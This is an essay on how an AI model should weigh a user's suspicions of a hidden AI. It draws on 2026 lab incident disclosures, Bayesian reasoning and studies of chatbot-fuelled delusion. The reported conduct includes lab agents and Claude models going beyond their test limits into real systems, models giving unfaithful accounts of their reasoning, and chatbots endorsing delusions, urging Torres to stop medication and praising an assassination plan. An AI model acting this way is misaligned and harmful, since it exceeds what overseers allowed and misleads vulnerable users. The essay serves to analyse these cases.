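In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed an unusual number of secrets, which gives some support to Mara's wariness of the laboratory's assistant. The dates of these disclosures give some idea of how long the companies hold things back and what an assistant could have told a user in the meantime.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

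On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an "internal frontier model" that OpenAI was still working to release. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The rest were still a remarkable output from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes researchers' objections to this lack of access.

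The model's existence was public by then. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, that it had begun training the model on 28 August and that the model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with more than 100 other open problems. Staff had been discussing how to break the news to mathematicians. The public therefore learned of the model within four weeks of the start of its training, but could not try it.

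OpenAI had done something similar at least twice earlier that year. In February it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, as described in *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026). In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Astra was released in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

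The company also disclosed two pauses in training, each after it had begun. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, revealed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited a July incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October and traces it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. On 26 September, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described the halt as a decision OpenAI had made only hours after another disclosure. If the November dates are right, the pause was already about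 five days old.

That other disclosure concerned events from the summer, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The agents seem to have obtained only public information, but OpenAI did not tell the public until 25 September that it was reviewing what they had done.

Anthropic's incidents are closer to what Mara has in mind. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during an exercise that required them to break into a fictional computer and retrieve hidden information. According to TechSpot, the incidents spanned six runs, and one of the three models involved was an internal research system. In September, after disclosing a fourth incident, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which explained that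 the prompts had described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. The company judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

In the most recent case, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described two cryptographic attacks and noted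 that they did not affect any system in use. The companies probably withheld the later findings because they are more dangerous, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing them.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and when, but outsiders supplied a little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident with Claude on 4 August. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

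### Which of Mara's claims gain from this

The claim that companies have stronger models they haven't released is true, at least of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI described an unreleased model with abilities that its public products lacked, and both companies were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses. An assistant can agree with Mara about this. It would be less safe to agree with whatever she adds about the model's abilities or the company's reasons for holding it back.

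The escape claim has precedents. Models from both companies have acted outside the limits of their tests or instructions, so Mara isn't being fanciful when she suspects a similar incident at another laboratory. She may also be right that an incident is still secret. Someone who guessed on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on outside websites and that the company had not yet told anyone would have been correct. Companies need time to find an incident, investigate it and warn the people affected, so there will often be a few the public has not heard about.

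But Mara thinks that one particular company is hiding an incident. The precedents make it more likely that concealment happens somewhere, but they don't point to the company she suspects. To link it to that company, she would need evidence such as a log, an affected organisation, a former employee's account or an outside evaluator's report. She also has to distinguish a company that is still investigating from one that has decided to conceal what it found. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, which suggests that some incidents may take a while to reach even the people who decide what to publish.

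These incidents add almost no support to the steering claim. The models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and they left records that investigators could read. Nothing in the incidents resembles a hidden intelligence that picks out one woman and signals to her through headlines. A better precedent would be a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them, to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect what they wrote. Facebook sorted users into groups at random and measured a tiny average effect, so the experiment makes secret tests on feeds more believable but does little to make personal messages more believable.

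### Whether large secrets leak

A common reply to claims like Mara's is that somebody would have talked. The physicist David Robert Grimes put this into mathematical form in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He assumed that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. If N people know, each with a yearly chance p, then the probability that the secret is out after t years is

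L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people reveals the secret in a given year. When p × N is small, this chance is almost equal to p × N, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. He used his lowest estimate, about four in a million per person per year, to be generous to conspirators. He reckoned that faking the Moon landing would have required about 411,000 people to keep quiet, and his formula gives such a secret a 95 percent chance of coming out in less than four years.

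The same formula gives a very different answer for a recent incident at one laboratory. If 200 employees knew about it, the chance of exposure within six months would be about 0.04 percent. If 2,000 knew, the chance within a year would still be under 1 percent. Grimes's formula therefore doesn't support telling Mara that the escape claim would have leaked by now.

Another problem with Grimes's estimate is that he could only study secrets that people had exposed. If, for each of those, nine more of similar size and length never came out, the true value of p would be ten times lower. A secret kept by 100,000 people would then have about a 33 percent chance of exposure within ten years, instead of about 97 percent. Nobody knows how many secrets have been kept successfully, or therefore how large the correction should be. The disclosures of 2026 have the same limitation, since we cannot tell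 from them how much the companies have never disclosed.

Part of the argument still holds: whatever the value of p, a secret is more likely to come out if more people know it or if they have to keep it for longer, provided p is similar in the cases being compared. This counts against a version of the steering claim that involves every AI company, the news sites and the auditors over many years. It has no definite bearing on Mara's version, because she has not said how many people are involved. Grimes also left out disclosures that organisations decide to make themselves, which is how most of the 2026 cases became public.

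### What an assistant can know about its maker and itself

Mara could ask the assistant whether its maker has a secret system, but the assistant usually has no way to know, because it has only its training and the text it receives. An assistant that OpenAI released in July 2026 could not have learned in training about a model that the company started to train on 28 August. If a user had asked in early September whether such a model existed, and the assistant had said no, its answer would have been wrong and uninformed. A company could put confidential documents in the training data, but it has good reason not to, because users are persistent at getting models to repeat what they have learned.

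An assistant also doesn't remember what other models have done. The copy of Claude that answers Mara has no memory of Anthropic's test runs unless someone gives it the records. Even the models in those runs were unreliable sources about their own situation, because their prompts falsely told them that they had no internet access, and they could have simply repeated this.

Hidden instructions are different, because the assistant can read them. Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from the user, before the conversation. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's assistant, kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and it told some users that its creators had instructed it to discuss the subject. xAI then admitted that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. So an assistant's account of its instructions can be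 useful evidence. A denial is weaker evidence, since the same instructions may require secrecy, and an assistant may also invent a prompt for a user who demands one. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants it to behave, lets it keep a system prompt confidential but not deny having one.

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues, 2025) also tested how well models can report what training did to them. The researchers trained models on examples of risky choices that never described the choices as risky. When asked, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. Some models could also report to a degree that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, but they could not normally state what the trigger was. An assistant may therefore accurately report some of its own habits and still be unable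 to describe a hidden one in useful detail.

A model's reports about what is happening inside it at a given moment are also patchy. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. That is more often than guessing could explain, but the model still usually missed a direct change to its workings.

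Models also give explanations that don't match what they did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had found the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), also from Anthropic, examined cases in which a hint added to a question had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged this risk and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this way.

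The models in these experiments are older than the ones Mara might use, and newer ones may be better at reporting on themselves. But even an assistant with better introspection could not use it to find out what is on its maker's other computers. And if training had given the assistant a hidden purpose, its denial would be weak evidence, even if it sounded sincere.

### An interested witness

An interested witness is a source with a stake in the question. When Mara asks the assistant about its maker, the assistant is an interested witness, because the maker trained it and can tell it what to keep quiet about. People routinely judge such witnesses by asking how likely the witness would be to give the same answer if the truth were different.

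Suppose Mara thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the laboratory has a hidden system working through its assistant. Suppose also that the assistant would "confess" 4 percent of the time if the system exists and 3 percent of the time if it does not. These numbers are invented, but the two confession rates are close because the assistant probably has no information about whether such a system exists, and it sometimes writes a dramatic confession either way.

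Out of 1,000 possible situations like Mara's, 300 contain a hidden system and 700 do not. The assistant denies that there is one in 288 of the 300 and 679 of the 700, so after a denial the probability of a hidden system is 288 out of 967, or 29.8 percent. It confesses in the other 12 and 21, so after a confession the probability is 12 out of 33, or 36.4 percent. Mara is wrong to take a denial as proof of the system, since a denial lowers the probability very slightly, from 30 percent to 29.8. An assistant would be about as wrong to expect its denial to settle the matter.

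A well-placed human witness would be far more useful. An engineer might, for example, admit to the system with probability 0.60 if it existed and falsely claim it existed with probability 0.01 if it did not. Her denial would lower Mara's probability from 30 percent to about 15 percent, and her admission would raise it to about 96 percent. She may have as much of a stake in the matter as the assistant does, but she is a better witness because she has relevant knowledge.

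Mara is unlikely to ask only once. If she starts a new chat each time and stops when she gets a confession, she will probably get one eventually, whatever the truth is. Leading questions have a similar effect, because they make a confession more probable in both cases:

| What Mara has obtained | Chance if the system exists | Chance if it does not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial to one neutral question | 0.960 | 0.970 | 29.8% |
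| A confession to one neutral question | 0.040 | 0.030 | 36.4% |
| At least one confession in 20 new chats | 0.558 | 0.456 | 34.4% |
| At least one confession in 100 new chats | 0.983 | 0.952 | 30.7% |
| A confession after an evening of leading questions | 0.600 | 0.590 | 30.4% |

The table assumes that the chats are independent and that she remembers only whether a confession occurred. If she also counted the denials, a first confession on the twenty-ninth attempt would leave her estimate a little below 30 percent, because the 28 earlier denials would slightly outweigh it.

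Screenshots on social media have the same weakness. If no hidden system existed and a million people each asked the neutral question once, about 30,000 would still receive a confession. Only those people would have something exciting to post.

### Eugene Torres's confession

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* described a real confession in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling*. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Over the following days, ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. It advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see less of other people. When he asked whether he could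 fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he completely believed he could, it said he would not fall.

Torres eventually suspected that ChatGPT was lying and confronted it. It replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It also claimed that it had wanted to break him, that it had done the same to twelve other people, and that it was now going through a "moral reformation". Torres believed this too. ChatGPT then gave him a plan for exposing the deception, which included contacting OpenAI and the press, and that was how Hill heard from him.

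ChatGPT's confession to Eugene Torres is probably almost no evidence that anyone had a plan to break him. A confession sounds more credible than a denial because people rarely invent things that could ruin them, and courts sometimes admit statements against the speaker's own interest that they would otherwise exclude as hearsay for the same reason. That reasoning doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which could not lose a job or go to prison. After days of talk about a false world and people who wake up in it, and then an accusation of lying, an admission of guilt was a very natural continuation of the text. ChatGPT would probably have written much the same thing whether or not there was a plan.

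Part of the confession was true. ChatGPT had told Torres false and dangerous things, and he could confirm this by rereading the conversation. But nothing in the conversation would have let him check the claims about its motive and its other victims, and there is no sign that ChatGPT could see what had happened to twelve strangers. A confession that mixes both kinds of claim is risky because the true part makes the rest sound better supported than it is.

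In a video posted a month after Hill's article, Geoff Lewis also said that the system had ended twelve lives. The two statements count for much less than two independent ones because they may have the same origin. Lewis had been using ChatGPT too, and he may have read about Torres. Twelve is also a common number in stories. Somebody who already believed in a hidden system could still easily take the statements as two witnesses agreeing.

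### What an honest reply can assert

An assistant can say plainly that AI companies have unreleased models, that some models have entered real systems during tests, and that companies sometimes disclose these things weeks or months later. It should give dates and sources so that the user can check these claims. If it has no information about a secret system at a particular laboratory, it can say so, and add that it would probably have none even if the system existed.

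An assistant should not say that no such system exists. An assistant that had told users in early September 2026 that OpenAI had no stronger model in development would have looked foolish or dishonest by the end of the month. Its users would then have had a good reason to distrust it that did not depend on any conspiracy theory.

The assistant can admit that it doesn't know about the laboratory without treating all three of Mara's claims as equally open. It can tell her that the steering claim is very improbable, because the reasons don't depend on her trusting the assistant. Ordinary recommendation software explains the headlines, and she has observed nothing that the hidden intelligence would explain better.

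Because the assistant's own testimony is such weak evidence, it should direct her to checks that other people carry out. For the escape claim, these include reports from the UK AI Security Institute and from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that the company has let examine its models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The EU's AI Act adds a legal check by requiring makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its duties under the Act.

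These checks are far from perfect. The companies invited the evaluators and agreed the terms of access with them, the evaluators may have to delay publication, and regulators can keep what they receive confidential. If Mara's own laboratory has no such arrangement, the assistant should tell her so. Still, an evaluator who has read the logs is in a position to know whether an incident took place, and getting it wrong could damage the evaluator's reputation.

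To test the steering claim, Mara needs to check her news feed. She could read the explanation many platforms give for showing an item, or ask the company for the data it holds on her, which European law entitles people to do. She could also write down what she expects to happen to the headlines and then clear her reading history. If ordinary software is responding to her clicks, the stories about hidden AI should appear less often for a while. She would have to decide beforehand what she would conclude if they did.

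## Agreement and elaboration

Mara is unlikely to test her news feed if she thinks the assistant has already agreed with her. She may think so even if it never said she was right, because people can also hear agreement in a sympathetic remark or a tidy summary of their own words.

### Five replies that look alike

Suppose Mara writes that a headline this morning repeated a phrase from last night's chat, and that the hidden intelligence put it there for her. The assistant could respond in any of five ways, and a single reply often combines several.

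| What the assistant does | Example | What this asserts about the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that it has understood | "You saw last night's phrase in a headline, and you think someone placed it there." | Nothing |
| Acknowledges a feeling | "That sounds frightening." | Nothing |
| Grants a possibility | "A company could tailor a headline to one reader." | Such a thing could happen |
| Agrees | "Yes, it was meant for you." | Mara is right |
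| Elaborates | "It chose the morning because you are alone then." | Mara is right, and there is more to the story |

A summary of a user's claims is neutral only if it attributes them to the user, with a phrase such as "you think". The codebook that Moore and colleagues wrote for labelling chat logs includes an example of a summary in which the reply tells a user that they have "essentially outlined a system that" stores magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc. The reply adds nothing to the user's description, but it describes the system as if it would work. A user could easily mistake this for an expert's approval.

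Sympathy can go wrong in a similar way. If the assistant tells Mara "It must be frightening that it's watching you," it assumes the watcher is real, and she may not notice that the assistant has conceded the point. "It must be frightening to feel watched" responds to her fear without making that assumption.

Almost anything is possible, but people seldom call something possible unless they take it seriously. If the assistant told Mara that her sister could work for the hidden intelligence, Mara would reasonably infer that the assistant had some grounds for thinking so. An assistant that grants a possibility should therefore say roughly how likely it is and what else would explain the headline.

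Agreement is sometimes correct, as it would be for Mara's claim about a stronger model. Agreement is sycophantic when the assistant would have agreed regardless of the evidence, or when it agrees with a whole message because one part is true.

### Agreement that comes from the user's own words

When the assistant agrees about the headline, everything it knows about the headline came from Mara. It did not see her feed. Let W be what she wrote, H her claim that someone placed the headline for her, and A the assistant's agreement. Then

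P(A | W and H) = P(A | W and not H)

because the assistant responds to her words, and with those fixed, the truth of H makes no further difference to its reply. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the agreement should not change her mind at all. It isn't the testimony of a second witness. It is her own testimony in different words.

The equation holds only if the assistant has no other information about H. It may have learned something from its training or a web search about whether a laboratory has published an incident report, for instance, and then its agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose Mara gives such a claim a 10 percent chance, and a sycophantic assistant would agree with her 95 percent of the time if she is right and 85 percent of the time if she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her estimate only to about 11 percent, while its disagreement should lower it to less than 4 percent.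 The more readily a source agrees, the more informative its rare disagreements are. Mara is therefore mistaken to trust the assistant's agreement and treat its disagreement as concealment.

Repetition adds no evidence either. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Mara does much the same if she describes the headline in ten new chats and collects ten agreements. Geoff Lewis made a similar mistake when he took ChatGPT's version of his own prompt for independent recognition.

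### Why it persuades anyway

People ordinarily check their impressions against other people's, and this is usually sensible. The philosopher Lucy Osler gives the example of hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner whether they hear it too, in case it is only her tinnitus. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), Osler argues that a chatbot can seem to offer this kind of check. It replies at once, remembers the user's name and writes as though it lived in the same world. Its fluency and apparent knowledge also give it some of the authority of a reference book. Its approval can feel like another person's even to users who don't believe it is a person.

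But the chatbot usually accepts the user's account as its starting point. Osler imagines asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude treats this as a difficult family situation and suggests talking to her mother, looking into Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. A friend who knew the family might have asked, "What inheritance?" Better fact-checking would not entirely solve this, because there may be no record of what Osler's mother owns, or of much of what Mara reports about her own life.

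Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent the preceding weeks talking to Sarai, a companion on the Replika app. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan "very wise" and assured him that he was well trained. Clinicians later judged that he had psychosis, and a court sentenced him for treason. Although his story did not involve a hidden AI, Sarai played both of the roles that Osler thinks chatbots combine. It was a place to work out a plan, as a notebook might have been, and a companion that approved of the plan.

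Osler calls the result a distributed delusion, and says that people can hallucinate "with" AI as well as receive false statements from it. The phrase comes from a theory in the philosophy of mind that thinking can extend beyond the brain into notebooks, phones and conversations. As she acknowledges, one can reject the theory and still accept that a chatbot may help maintain a false belief it did not introduce. She also suggests that Sarai's approval helped turn Chail's belief into action, since people with delusions often do not act on them. She says this is speculative, and one case can't show whether it is true.

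Companies have a financial reason to leave some sycophancy in their models. In Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, Osler argues that less flattery could mean less use, and therefore less profit. She points to the complaints that followed the release of the less sycophantic GPT-5, after which OpenAI said it would make the model warmer and friendlier.

### What the logs of 19 users contain

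Moore and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about how often chatbots agree and elaborate in cases that go badly. Their 19 users volunteered through a survey or through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The researchers defined 28 codes, each for something a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message in the logs. Human raters then checked 560 messages, 20 for each code. The model matched the majority of the raters 77.9 percent of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.566 between the model and the majority and 0.613 among the raters.

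These overall scores conceal large differences between the codes:

| What the chatbot does | Average share of its messages | Messages the model flagged in the check, and how many the raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
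| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% | None flagged |

The figure for claims of sentience looks fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance, which covers statements that the user is chosen or that their ideas will change history, is probably much too high. If raters would reject flagged messages at the same rate throughout the logs, the true share would be closer to 12 percent than 37.5 percent, though 13 messages are too few for a precise estimate.

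The 65 percent figure counts reassurance about feelings as well as praise for ideas, two of the acts that Mara's assistant needs to keep apart, so it doesn't show that chatbots agreed with false beliefs in two messages out of three. The paper's overall figure for sycophancy, which it gives as more than 70 percent in one place and more than 80 in another, also counts messages that only restate what the user said. The share of messages endorsing a delusion is a better measure of agreement. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5 percent of their messages, about half the chatbots' rate. Chatbots usually write longer messages, which have more room for an endorsement, but the difference still suggests that they were not just passive listeners.

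The rarest behaviour in the table, dismissing counterevidence, is the most interesting for this topic. The paper's appendix records 6,145 messages in which a chatbot did this, with at least five in the logs of 16 of the 19 users. In one example, a test of a user's mathematical idea had failed to produce a result. The chatbot replied that this didn't make the idea wrong, and that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". Another user brought articles and the accounts of people they knew as evidence against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger, because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". In both cases the chatbot supplied the excuse that protected the belief, and in the second the result was a self-sealing narrative about hidden AI.

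However, the 2.7 percent is hard to interpret. By majority vote, the raters found no dismissal in the 20 messages they checked for this code, so the check cannot show how often the model was right. A chatbot also cannot dismiss counterevidence until someone mentions it. It would be more useful to know how often chatbots dismissed counterevidence when it came up, but the researchers did not count that.

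The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it cannot show that chatbots behave differently with people who become deluded. One user accounts for 31 percent of the messages, but the percentages in the table are averages that weight each user equally. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81 percent were with GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model that is now old. GPT-5, which accounted for 11.8 percent, also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but there were too few messages for a fair comparison.

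### A feedback loop

If a chatbot's agreement makes a user more confident, the user may write with more conviction, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this an "echo chamber of one". (*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce.) They think the chatbot returns users' own interpretations to them, distorted and amplified, in what looks like outside confirmation.

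To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 short conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six response styles. Each conversation began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message. More paranoid messages from either side tended to precede more paranoid replies from the other. This shows that language models can push one another toward paranoia when researchers assign them these roles, but it doesn't show that they do this to people. Dohnány and colleagues describe much of their proposal as speculative.

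Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the logs of the same 19 users. They started with the labels that marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. They then estimated how far each delusional message raised the odds of another one, separately for four pathways of influence. On each pathway, a message has an initial strength β and fades at a rate λ, so that after n further messages by the person or chatbot it influences,

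influence = β × e^(−λn)

The half-life, or the number of messages it takes the influence to halve, is 0.693 / λ. They measured influence on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life in messages | Average influence once messages accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
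| User to the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on users began weaker but lasted longer, and it became the larger of the two after about two messages. Even so, a single chatbot message lost half its influence in less than one further message from the user. The effect lasts mainly because new delusional messages arrive before the influence of the old ones has faded. Once the chatbot's accumulated influence on the user was high, it tended to stay high for about nine of the user's messages, compared with four of the chatbot's messages for influence in the other direction.

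The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. In about a quarter of its messages, its earlier endorsements had raised the odds of another more than sevenfold. This makes sense because a model's previous answers are part of the text it continues. For Mara, it means that an assistant's first "yes" makes the next one more likely even if she adds nothing new, and by the end of a long evening, its agreement may come as much from its own earlier replies as from what she has said.

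The model fit the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on users. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely reflect delusions that would have developed in the same way without them. It isn't proof, because Mehta and colleagues observed the order of messages but did not control what the chatbots wrote. A change of topic or a sleepless night might have made both sides' later messages more delusional. An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would involve trying to make people deluded. Errors in the labels also affect the analysis, which leaves out what happened when a chatbot disagreed.

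### Why invented detail feels like confirmation

An assistant can respond to a user's vague worry by suggesting a mechanism for it. McGill University published an account of a test in which researchers gave Google's Gemini a series of subtle delusions. When they mentioned a faint humming at night, like a signal, Gemini suggested that it might be "vibrational information". They later asked for a list of London's tallest buildings with public access. When they finally said they were going to the tallest one to share their message with the world, Gemini wished them luck.

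The hum began as a sound and became a kind of message, although nobody had learned anything more about it. Adding details to a story can only make the whole story less probable, or at best leave it as probable as before, because every detail is another thing that could be false. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a hidden intelligence is steering Mara's feed. The assistant now tells her that the laboratory's own safety team built it, that it signals through the morning headlines, and that it chose her because she had noticed an earlier leak. Even if these details had generous chances of 30, 20 and 10 percent, each assuming that everything before it was true, the probability of the full story would be

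0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,300. The original claim is still at 2 percent, because the assistant would have invented such details whether or not it was true.

People tend to feel that added detail makes a story more likely, not less. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every bank teller active in the movement is also a bank teller. The extra detail made Linda easier to picture, and participants seem to have judged probability by how easily they could picture her.

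People also have a good reason to trust detail. A witness who was present can usually say more than one who wasn't, and a liar who gives names and dates risks being checked. If an engineer told Mara the name of the secret project and the floor it occupied, the detail would make her account more credible, especially once some of it had proved correct. A language model can produce names and floors easily and without risk. Its details also tend to fit together, which would be impressive if they came from separate witnesses, but a single author can make any number of details agree.

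A more detailed story also has more ways to match events by chance. Suppose that after a month of elaboration Mara's narrative contains 20 names, times and symbols, and that each has a 5 percent chance of turning up in her feed on a given day. If they turn up independently, the chance of at least one match that day is 64 percent. She will notice the matches, probably without counting the details that didn't turn up.

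More detail could help her test the story, since a claim that the system will signal at seven tomorrow morning can turn out to be false. But if no signal comes and the assistant explains at five past seven that the system has changed its schedule, the new detail only protects the story from being disproved.

### Spiral personas

Elaborations can also pass from one person's chatbot to another's. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes a search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners said their chatbots had awakened. The chatbots had taken on similar characters, which Lopez calls spiral personas because they wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and consciousness. User and persona often posted as a pair, or "dyad". They shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files describing a particular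 persona so that a user can restore it later or on another company's model. Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025 and a surge that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

Someone whose chatbot starts writing about spirals can find many strangers online describing the same thing. If they all copied the same seeds into the same model, their reports are not independent evidence that they have met the same hidden being. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. Moore and colleagues' logs include a similar case on a small scale. One user had a chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations, and the chatbot described the results as "emergent behavior".

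Lopez goes further and suggests that most of these personas are parasites, which benefit from getting users to spread them. The essay adds that parasitism need not be intentional, that many cases seem harmless, and that psychosis is the exception. But Lopez relied mostly on public posts and found few transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot first proposed the posting. In a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one reader suggested that the users may believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. *Persona Parasitology* tries to work out what the comparison with parasites would predict, and accepts that the comparison fails in important ways. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) disputes two of the essay's claims, but praises its fieldwork as more thorough than anyone else's.

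Lopez's fieldwork is more valuable than the idea that personas have interests of their own, because anyone can paste in a seed and see what happens. The idea of interests goes well beyond the evidence. A chain letter has no interests, but it spreads because people copy it. Lopez also found personas that opposed the talk of spirals and described themselves as just mirroring their users, which suggests that ordinary sycophancy may explain much of the other personas' behavior.

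### A thriller that becomes evidence

Suppose Mara had instead asked the assistant to help her write a thriller about a hidden AI that steers people through headlines. The assistant names the AI Lantern, gives it a motive and a control room in Oslo, and drafts a leaked memo. This is extensive elaboration, but it is harmless. Neither Mara nor the assistant claims that Lantern exists, so the details don't confirm a belief in it. This would still be true if the memo were very convincing, or if Mara researched real laboratories and worked on the book every night. It would be insulting and tiresome for the assistant to keep interrupting to remind her that Lantern was imaginary.

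A few weeks later she writes that Lantern was in her feed again this morning. She may be joking, and the assistant can ask. If she isn't, she has started using something from the book to explain an event outside it. She might also cite the memo as proof of what laboratories do, cancel a dinner because Lantern would know where she was, or decide that Lantern had influenced her sister. In each case an invented detail has become her reason for believing or doing something in the real world.

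Some people do move from fiction to belief. At least three of the 19 summaries in Moore and colleagues' appendix begin with fiction: one user was discussing science fiction, another was writing a screenplay, and a third was writing stories about cosmology. The first came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them. Mehta and colleagues also noticed conversations that seemed to start as role-play and gradually turn into belief. These cases don't show that writing fiction with a chatbot is dangerous in general, because people who wrote a screenplay without problems had no reason to join Moore and colleagues' study.

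The change can be difficult to see in the text. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the labelling model tell role-play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes. Unlike that model, the assistant can ask a question. It might ask whether to move the control room from Oslo to Lima. An author will consider whether this improves the plot, while someone who has begun to believe in Lantern may object that the control room isn't in Lima. Novelists get attached to their inventions too, so the objection proves little by itself, but the question is normal between collaborators and doesn't accuse the user of anything.

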